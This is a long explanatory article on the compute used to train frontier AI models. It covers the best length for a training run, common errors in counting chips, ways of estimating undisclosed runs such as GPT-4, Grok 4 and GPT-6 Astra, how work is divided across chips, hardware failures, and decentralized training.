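But training methods improve during a long run. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. Suppose the buyer with 1,000 H100s waits a year and then trains with the latest methods. An equally good model would need a third of the computation, so the run would take 205 days. The buyer would finish on day 570, about six weeks earlier than by starting at once, and could use the chips for other work during the first year.

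Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a general argument. A developer has a deadline and a fixed budget, and has to choose when to buy chips and start. Starting later means better chips and better methods but less time. Suppose the amount of useful training a dollar buys per day grows exponentially at a rate g a year, and the developer is stuck with whatever was available at the start. A run of L years that ends on the deadline then achieves an amount proportional to

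L × e^(−gL).

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. The faster the field moves, the shorter the best run.

Using the growth rates they had in 2022, Sevilla and colleagues calculated that the best length for a training run was 3.6 years if only hardware improved, and 1.2 years if methods improved too. In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer estimates that methods were improving threefold a year and the computing a dollar buys was growing 1.35-fold a year. As exponential rates these are 1.10 and 0.30, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in the growth rates, it could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

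However, a run can be a few months shorter or longer than nine months with little loss. With g at 1.40, a six-month run and a one-year run both achieve about 94% of the maximum. The loss grows to about 30% at 18 months and more than half at two years. The argument is therefore much stronger against the four-year run above than against a twelve-month run.

The best length for a training run also depends on how the developer gets the chips. A growing company can add new ones partway through a run. If only hardware and budgets are improving, this removes the reason to wait for a bigger budget. If methods are improving too, the 2022 growth rates give a best length of 10.2 months. Renting favors shorter runs. A customer who needs only a small part of a cloud company's capacity does best to wait until near the deadline, then rent a very large number of chips for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues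 did not study that case in detail. They also expect their figures to be too high, because unpredictable progress is another reason not to commit chips to one long run.

Developers may not plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* tests the theory on real training runs and disputes it. The commenter who mentioned Llama 3 still expects an upper limit of about a year, but concedes that developers mostly compare the improvement they see during training with the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. That comparison would also discourage very long runs, though for a different reason.

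Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest at the time. If this continues, the longest runs will reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with an estimated range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers will need faster clusters to keep increasing training compute at the same rate. To increase it fivefold a year, a developer needs about 3.6 times as much computing speed each year while runs are still getting 1.4 times longer, and five times as much once they stop.

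### Mistakes that throw the count off

Most bad chip counts come from putting the wrong speed into the formula. With the H100's 16-bit figure for sparse arithmetic, a GPT-4-scale run seems to need 3,400 chips instead of the correct 6,800. Someone who uses the 8-bit sparse figure from Nvidia's table, 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, for a 16-bit run gets 1,700 chips.

Another easy mistake is to combine a utilisation measured against one precision with the peak speed for another. NVIDIA reported up to 1,960 trillion FLOP/s per GB200 on a standard benchmark based on training Llama 3.1 405B. That is 78% of the chip's 16-bit peak, which would be close to impossible in 16-bit arithmetic, so the test almost certainly used lower precision. Against the 8-bit peak it is 39%. Either percentage gives the right chip count when paired with its own peak speed, but pairing 78% with the 8-bit peak would halve the estimate.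 *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* avoids the confusion by dividing its 4-bit results by the 16-bit peak and stating that the resulting figures don't measure how busy the 4-bit circuits are.

Supercomputer rankings cause the opposite error because they use 64-bit arithmetic. Alps, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus, scored 434 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the ranking test, but its 10,752 GPUs have a combined 16-bit peak about 25 times higher. Alps would look far too slow to have trained Apertus in a few months if judged by its ranking score.

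People also confuse chips with the racks, modules and servers that hold them. The 64,000 GB200s for a frontier-scale run would fill about 890 racks. If someone mistakes a rack's advertised speed, which includes sparsity, for the speed of one chip, the formula gives about 450 "chips", which is 144 times too few. "One GB200" is ambiguous because Nvidia also uses the name for a module with two GPUs. The number of GPUs per server, or node, also varies. Each server in Meta's cluster held eight and each one in Alps holds four, so a government that announces "1,000 nodes" could mean 4,000 chips or 8,000.

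Finally, people mistakenly compare a speed with a total. Engineers add to the confusion by writing "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second and "TFLOPs" for trillions of operations, and often swapping the two. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A cluster with a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, reaches that total in 29 days at 40% utilisation, though it can look a million times too small if the two numbers are compared directly.

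## Estimating training runs that developers do not disclose

The training runs of Apertus and Llama 3.1 are easy to estimate because their developers published the numbers of parameters, tokens and chips. The companies with the largest models publish far less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, lists dozens of benchmark scores but no parameter count, token count or training time. Outsiders have to work from other evidence, such as an executive's remark, a leak or a satellite image of a data centre. They can use it to estimate the number of operations in four ways, some much less accurate than others.

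### Four methods and their errors

The most accurate method is 6ND, which has an error of around 10% when a developer publishes the numbers of active parameters and tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's database of models, its analysts prefer to count operations when they can, because this doesn't require them to assume a utilisation rate. But the leading American companies usually keep both numbers secret. Because 6ND multiplies the two numbers, guessing double the true value for each makes the estimate four times too high.

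Analysts can also start from the hardware. OpenAI said that it trained one version of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100, an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100, has a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation, which gives

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The assumed utilisation usually causes only a modest error. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large runs, so someone who assumes 40% will rarely be off by more than a third. Not knowing the precision can cause a larger error. The developers of MedBERT, a model for medical records, trained it for a week on a single V100 but did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's fast matrix circuits, and these details could change the compute estimate fourfold. For an undisclosed run, the largest errors usually come from estimating the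 number of chips and days.

Spending and electricity use give indirect estimates of chip-hours. In a statement recorded on a blog by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI used the same statement to estimate 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. Much of that range comes from the vagueness of "a few tens", but prices also vary, and a figure for "training" can include failed attempts and experiments as well as the final run.

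To estimate training compute from electricity use, an analyst needs to know how much power each chip uses, including its share of the power for supporting equipment. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. In its study of xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 for other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because the average draw during training is below the peak. The result is about 1.28 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. If a company said that a run on H100s had used 100 gigawatt-hours, the run would have taken about 78 million chip-hours and, at 40% utilisation, 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

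Even the overheads are uncertain. The formula in Epoch AI's database guide gives a peak of 1.38 kilowatts per H100, while the factors in the Grok 4 study give 1.71, or 24% more. Assuming the wrong chip is a more serious mistake, since newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity.

When nothing about the hardware is public, analysts can try to infer training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI collected scores for models with known training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. To estimate an undisclosed model's compute, its analysts looked up the model's score on each curve and took the median of the results. They tested the method on models with known compute that they had left out of the fit. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1 405B the estimate was about a third too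 low, and for DeepSeek-V2, a predecessor of V3, it was 4.6 times too high.

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores gives too high a figure when a developer has better data or methods, because its model scores higher for the same compute. Epoch AI reduced this problem by comparing recent models only with others at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because they also score higher by using more computation when they answer. Most leading models now do this, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to the compute used in the newest training runs.

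### Combining the evidence

Epoch AI often has to combine methods. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it put together hardware details and benchmark scores to reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its database then labels each model by how far the true values could be from the recorded ones, with 90% confidence:

| Label | Possible error in either direction | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | Published totals, or full hardware details with only utilisation missing |
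| Likely | 10 times | Some important details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | About 31 times | Plausible ranges for the hardware and training time |

The label applies to the least certain of three values: training compute, parameter count and the amount of training data. A model can therefore be labeled "Speculative" even if its training compute is fairly well known.

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, a factor of 31 either side of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives a range from about 7 × 10^23, little more than twice GPT-3's total, to 6.5 × 10^26, more than the estimate for Grok 4. Most people who quote the GPT-4 figure leave out this uncertainty. If the leaked details are genuine, they suggest a much narrower range.

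### GPT-4, from a leak

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute. The best-known account of the model's design and training is *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Its central claim, as summarised in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100s for 90 to 100 days. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reposts the leaked details, adds a utilisation of 32–36%, which it attributes partly to frequent failures and restarts.

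An A100 has a dense 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At one third utilisation, 90 days gives

25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 × 0.333 ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP,

and 100 days gives 2.2 × 10^25. Using the extremes of the leaked utilisation as well widens the range to 1.9–2.4 × 10^25. The leak also puts GPT-4 at about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, counting repeated text, and 6ND then gives 2.2 × 10^25. This agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation. Someone who knew one set of numbers could have calculated the other.

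Some of the leak's other figures are less consistent. *GPT-4 Tokens* estimates the cost at $63 million, at about $1 per A100-hour, which implies about 63 million hours. But 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days make 54 to 60 million hours. According to the leak, about 8,192 H100s could also have done the pre-training in about 55 days, which would require 56% of the chips' 16-bit peak. At 40%, they would take 77 days. The first discrepancy is small enough to be rounding, and the second concerns a hypothetical run, so neither gives much reason to doubt the 2 × 10^25 estimate.

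### GPT-4.5 and the smaller GPT-5

Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, vary by method. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. Its study of OpenAI's spending instead used evidence about hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, to estimate that training took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of those ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26. Even the lowest hardware estimate is nearly twice the benchmark estimate.

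The hardware figure is probably closer. Transformer reports that GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment, and the benchmark method underestimates the compute of a model that gained less than usual from its training. A third estimate falls within the hardware range. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10^26. To test this, tmychow used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024, which differ greatly in size but presumably little in training efficiency. If the trend among them also holds for OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as a tenfold increase would predict.

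OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search. But it probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that it let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. As an illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

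OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had too little time, because scaling up post-training takes a lot of specially made data and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Anthropic's models were also consistently better at coding, so OpenAI would have lost customers by waiting.

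OpenAI's chip supply also suggests that GPT-5 did not match the scale-up of previous GPT generations, which had each used roughly 100 times more compute than the last. Another such increase would have required around 10^27 FLOP or more. In Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have had to use around half of them for three months to train a model on that scale. He says this "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed the GPUs for users and experiments.

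A version number is therefore a poor guide to the size of a training run. A smaller final run also doesn't mean that the model took less compute to develop. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. There is also no agreed way to count the compute behind text that a larger model generates to train a smaller one. If the larger model's own training is included, the smaller model's total could be far higher.

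### Grok 4 and the largest Claude models

In September 2026, a summary of findings on Epoch AI's website still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for its predecessor, Grok 3, was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

The Grok 4 estimate depends on what is known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI increased training afterward. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported xAI's statement that it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3, but this ratio can't be converted into a total without knowing the Grok 3 amount. Epoch AI says xAI's public statements are often vague and calls its own estimate very uncertain.

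Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It calculated the cost and electricity from the chip-hours, so they can't confirm the chip-hour estimate. If the run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the chips averaged 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak. That would be very high for a run with so much reinforcement learning, unless xAI did a good part of the work in 8-bit. At 40%, the same chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

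Anthropic's largest models are harder still to estimate. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and marked the figure as speculative. It based the estimate largely on comparisons with other models. Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had probably taken 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP, and might be comparable to GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. Anthropic disclosed no parameter count, architecture or training data for its 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. One outside estimate for Mythos 5 is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but it assumes that Anthropic trained the largest model its chips would comfortably allow.

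Anthropic's December 2026 statement that most of its models from that year took less than 10^26 FLOP does not rule this out, since Mythos 5 could be an exception. But it suggests outsiders have tended to guess too high. If most of the 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, Opus 4 may well have too.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said it built GPT-6 Astra with its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells in The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). These statements give the type of chip and a minimum number, but not how long the training run lasted.

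If the chips were GB200s, 100,000 of them running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would do 10^20 operations a second. The table shows how the total number of operations depends on training time and utilisation.

| Training time | 20% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 60 days | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
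| 90 days | 3.9 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 |
| 120 days | 5.2 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |

At 40% utilisation, Astra's run would have passed the estimate for Grok 4 after 58 days. At 20%, passing it would have taken nearly four months. Our World in Data's December 2026 ranking puts Astra first, which fits a run of two months or more.

Knowing the run's start and end dates would narrow the range most. The release date is a poor substitute, because OpenAI delayed the release for extra safety testing. Knowing whether the run used all the chips from beginning to end would also help. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the run "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, but he may have meant the peak number of chips.

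Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a run mostly in 8-bit precision could exceed the totals in the table, in theory by up to a factor of two. A large share of reinforcement learning would lower the totals by reducing utilisation. OpenAI also said that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If those models ran on the same 100,000 chips, they used some of the capacity that would otherwise have gone to Astra. The number of active parameters and pre-training tokens would allow a separate check of the pre-training compute, but OpenAI has published neither.

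Huang's post also caused confusion because it mentioned "100K+" and "NVLink72" together. PC Gamer took "100K+" to mean server racks. At 72 GPUs each, 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs. That is equivalent to about 18 million H100s, nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The Next Web concluded that Huang almost certainly meant 100,000 GPUs, in about 1,400 racks, and OpenAI's statement supports this.

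### Mistaking a company's fleet for its training cluster

The most common mistake is to assume that a company trained its model on all the chips it has or will need. For example, the well-known figure of 30,000 GPUs from the early days of ChatGPT comes from a projection by the market research firm TrendForce (2023) that OpenAI would need more than 30,000 A100s to run ChatGPT as a commercial product, rather than from a description of a training run.

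TrendForce separately estimated that processing the training data for the 2020 GPT model required about 20,000 A100-equivalents. It gave no duration, so the estimate can't be checked or converted into operations. At 30% utilisation, 20,000 A100-equivalents would have trained GPT-3 in two days, and about 430 could have trained it in 90 days.

The gap between fleet and cluster has since grown much larger in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Running OpenAI's whole fleet for 90 days at 40% utilization would give 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly seven times the 90-day figure for Astra. The 100,000 GB200s that OpenAI reported are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of that fleet, and OpenAI planned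 to expand the fleet greatly in 2026.

At the end of 2024, OpenAI had around 400,000 H100-equivalents, four to ten times the estimated size of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. The other chips were serving users or running experiments, and many were in other buildings. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used most of its compute that year for experiments rather than final training runs or inference.

Estimates based on spending can lead to the same error. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy enough chip time for 7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 70 times the limit that Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed under. Anthropic must have spent most of the money on something other than the final training of those models.

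A single data centre's capacity is a better guide than a whole company's, but it still gives only an upper limit. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, divided the capacity of the largest site by GPT-4's training compute to get the number of such runs it could complete in a month. The site could reach that number only if its operator used it for nothing else. The developer using a large site can also change. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so counting those chips towards xAI's next Grok model would credit them to the wrong developer.

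## Making thousands of chips work as one machine

The 6,800 H100s in the GPT-4-scale example are useful only if they can all work on the same model at once. No single chip can hold a large model while it trains, so developers divide the work among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. A buyer therefore also needs a fast network and a way to continue training when some chips break.

### Why one chip cannot hold the model

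In the usual 16-bit set-up, the chips store five numbers for each parameter:

| Stored number | Bytes per parameter | For a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight used in the arithmetic (16-bit) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradient (16-bit) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weight (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of past gradients (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of their squares (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB |
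| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

The gradient is the value the backward pass computes for each parameter. The last three numbers are the optimiser state, which the software uses to decide how far to move each parameter. Keeping gradients in 32 bits raises the total to 18 bytes, and using an optimiser with only one running average lowers it to 12.

Holding 16 TB takes 200 H100s with 80 GB each, or about 86 GB200s with 186 GB each, which is more than a full rack of 72. The chips also need room for the intermediate results of the forward pass. For GPT-3, storing just one list of numbers per layer takes 2.4 MB per token, or 4.8 GB for a passage of 2,048 tokens.

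In a mixture-of-experts model, idle experts take up memory too, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would need 25.6 TB at 16 bytes each, which is the memory of 320 H100s. A dense model with 49 billion parameters, the number V4-Pro uses for each token, would need ten H100s.

Training a frontier model in a reasonable time takes far more chips than fitting it in memory does. 200 H100s have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model's training state, but at 40% utilisation they would take more than eight years to finish a GPT-4-scale run. Finishing in 90 days takes 6,800 chips, which have enough memory for 34 copies of that training state.

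### Four ways to divide the work

Developers combine several methods, which differ mainly in how often the chips have to communicate.

| Method | What it divides | What the chips send | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The text, among copies of the model | Gradients | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Each matrix | Partial results for every token | Several times per layer |
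| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | The output of one group of layers | Whenever a small batch of text moves to the next group |
| Expert parallelism | The experts | Each token's numbers, to its experts and back | At every layer with experts |

Suppose the 34 copies split a step of 34 million tokens, as large as K2-Horizon's. Each copy processes a million tokens, then they average their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment. With 200 chips per copy, each chip holds 10 GB of gradients and sends roughly 20 GB during the averaging. That takes 0.4 seconds on a network that gives each chip 400 gigabits per second. If 32 billion of the trillion parameters are active, as in Kimi K2, the arithmetic for the step takes about 2.4 seconds, and the software can do much of the averaging during that time.

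Data parallelism can use only a limited number of chips. Adding copies of the model means either giving each copy less text per step or processing more text in each step, and beyond a certain size, larger steps make less progress per token. Developers can save memory by dividing the optimiser state among the copies instead of repeating it, but this increases traffic between chips.

Tensor parallelism needs much faster links. Each chip holds a slice of every matrix, and the chips have to add up their partial results before the next calculation can start. The standard method requires this exchange four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. If eight H100s trained GPT-3 this way, a 2,048-token passage would require 384 exchanges of about 50 MB and 0.68 seconds of arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The exchanges would take less than 0.1 seconds in total over Nvidia's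 NVLink connections inside a server. They would take about as long as the arithmetic if they went over a 400-gigabit network between servers.

Meta's engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a single rack, according to *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026). The paper estimates that a model trains about 16% faster on fully connected groups of 72 chips than on groups of 18.

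Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, so it works between racks, but it leaves chips idle. The last group of layers has nothing to do until the first text reaches it, and the first group waits at the end of the forward pass for the backward pass to return. With p groups of layers and m small batches of text per step, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

of the time. Eight groups and eight batches waste 47%, while eight groups and 64 batches waste 10%.

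Expert parallelism suits racks with many connected chips. The largest K2-Horizon model has 192 experts in most layers, so 64 chips could hold three experts each. At each of those layers, a token's numbers may have to travel to eight different chips and back. If many tokens choose the same expert, the other chips wait for the chip that holds it.

For the main part of Llama 3.1 405B's training, Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 chips, using eight-way tensor parallelism within each server and dividing the layers into 16 groups. It ran 128 copies, for a total of 16,384 chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes up 51 GB per chip, which leaves 29 GB of an H100's memory for everything else.

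### What interruptions cost

In ordinary training, all the copies have to finish a step before any of them can start the next, so one failed chip can stop the whole run. The more chips there are, the more often this happens:

hours between interruptions = GPU-hours between interruptions ÷ number of chips.

During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's cluster had 419 unexpected failures, or one every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. That is one failure per 51,000 GPU-hours, so a given chip would cause one about every six years. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour.

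Two years later, Meta had a similar interruption rate on much more complicated machines. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cluster in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta trained its Muse Wonder models. Those runs averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000.

Prometheus was far less reliable at first, with about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). One of the hardest problems was the NVLink network, which connects 72 chips in each group instead of the eight in an H100 server. With more than 600,000 connections, even slightly weak signals caused frequent trouble, so Meta began testing the links under heavy load before using the machines.

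ServerNews reports that interruptions fell to about 11 a day per 8,000 GPUs over the following year. But one interruption every 47,000 GPU-hours would mean only about four a day for that many GPUs. The figure of 11 may be older, or it may include problems that the other figure leaves out.

After a failure, the software has to detect the problem, restart the run and repeat the work done since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Quirk and colleagues give Meta's planning figures: a checkpoint every 250 seconds, 60 seconds to detect a fault and six minutes to restart. On average a failure comes halfway between checkpoints, so the loss is 125 + 60 + 360 = 545 seconds, or about nine minutes. The share of time lost is then

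number of chips × hours lost per interruption ÷ GPU-hours between interruptions.

At one failure per 47,000 GPU-hours, a run loses 16% of its time on 50,000 chips, 32% on 100,000 and 64% on 200,000. A larger cluster has to fail less often or recover faster to keep the same goodput, the share of cluster time that produces lasting progress. Lee and colleagues report goodput above 85% for Muse Wonder's pre-training and above 90% for its reinforcement learning. According to ServerNews, Meta limits the damage partly by confining a failure to one copy of the model while the others continue.

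Meta also keeps eight of the 72 chips in every rack as spares, ready to replace any of the 64 working ones. Quirk and colleagues compared this arrangement with using all 72 and keeping whole racks in reserve. The share of GPU time spent on productive work is almost the same, at 68.5% with spares in each rack and 68.8% without. (Both figures count idle spares as lost time, which Meta's 85% may not.) But the working chips run 3.4% faster when each rack has spares, because they can use the electricity the spares don't need. Overall, the racks with spares get about 2% more training done.

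These losses increase the number of chips a developer has to order. If the chips in a 90-day frontier-scale run reach 40% utilisation only while the run is going well, 85% goodput raises the number needed from 64,000 GB200s to 76,000. Adding eight spares for every 64 working chips raises the total to 85,000.

Failures probably will not prevent still larger runs. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* argues that saving checkpoints in the chips' own memory would allow training on millions of GPUs. A simulation in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that larger runs are feasible. It assumed one interruption per chip per year and software that can drop a failed group of chips within tens of seconds. With 150,000 chips, goodput was still 88%. At Meta's much lower interruption rate, a cluster would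 need about 800,000 chips to be interrupted as often as the simulated one.

### Pooling scattered chips

Ordinary data parallelism would be far too slow for universities or small companies to train a frontier model by combining their chips over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange of gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the full run would take 5,000 years.

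DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The sites then average their parameter changes and apply the average as one large update. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts traffic 500-fold, and in the original experiments the model was only slightly worse. Later versions send numbers with fewer bits, leave out small changes, or exchange part of the model while training continues.

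The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, with 100 steps between exchanges. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for seven, so communication took about 16% of the time.

The largest full pre-training run of this kind known by March 2026 produced Covenant 72B (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*). About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained the 72-billion-parameter model on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 1.5 times GPT-3's total, a 44th of the estimate for GPT-4, and a thousandth of a frontier-scale run. The developer, Covenant AI, says the model is competitive with conventionally trained models that used similar or more compute. Clark thinks it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

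According to the company 0G, a method called DiLoCoX has been used to train a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, but only for 4,000 steps on a small collection of text and over simulated connections.

Home computers cannot simply join a training run like Covenant 72B's, because DiLoCo normally requires each participant to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, 72 billion parameters take up 1.15 TB, which fits in the 1.44 TB of memory in a server with eight B200s but not in any home machine. Pluralis Research, another start-up, avoids this by dividing the layers among participants and compressing what they send, but its largest models have about 8 billion parameters.

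Splitting a training run across more sites can make it less efficient. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate, it reaches a factor of 2.1 at fifty sites. Ten thousand H100s in one building could complete a GPT-4-scale run in 61 days at 40% utilisation. With that penalty, the same chips spread across fifty buildings would need about 131 days to train an equally good model.

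That may be too pessimistic for newer methods. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips trains without waiting for the others, and a central program merges the updates that have arrived. Douillard and colleagues found that eight such groups matched conventional training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a separate test, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. Both tests were far below frontier scale, so the size of the penalty for a frontier model is still unknown.

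For training over the internet, Epoch AI expects collecting enough chips to be a bigger obstacle than slow connections. Folding@home, which simulated proteins, is the largest project to run on donated computing power. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The computing used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubts that internet-based runs will catch up this decade.

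### Linking a company's own data centres

The largest developers also train across several buildings, but they own or lease fast fibre between the buildings. Power and cooling limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a cluster of 83,000 GB200s that Meta has spread over five buildings, each with 30 megawatts of power. Meta's Prometheus cluster already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in multiple buildings, and the company plans to expand it to about a million.

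Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network layer that joins GPUs in different data centres and regions. This layer can carry 16–48 petabits (million billion bits) per second between two regions, according to Techstrong.it. The table shows how long two copies of a trillion-parameter model would take to average their 16-bit gradients if they could use the full speed of each connection.

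| Connection | Speed | Time per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet upload | 60 megabits per second | 6 days |
| Google DeepMind's four-region test | 5 gigabits per second | 1.8 hours |
| Meta's link between two regions | 16 petabits per second | 0.002 seconds |

At Meta's speed, the regions can exchange gradients after every step, so they don't need DiLoCo to reduce traffic. Light still takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre. That delay hardly matters for one exchange every few seconds, but the 384 exchanges in the GPT-3 example would spend at least 1.9 seconds in transit, nearly three times as long as the arithmetic. Developers therefore have to keep tensor parallelism inside the rack or server, even with the fastest fibre.

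## Experiments, money and power beyond the final run

The chip counts so far cover one successful training run. Before starting it, a developer has to work out what to train and how, mostly by training other models.

### What comes before the final run

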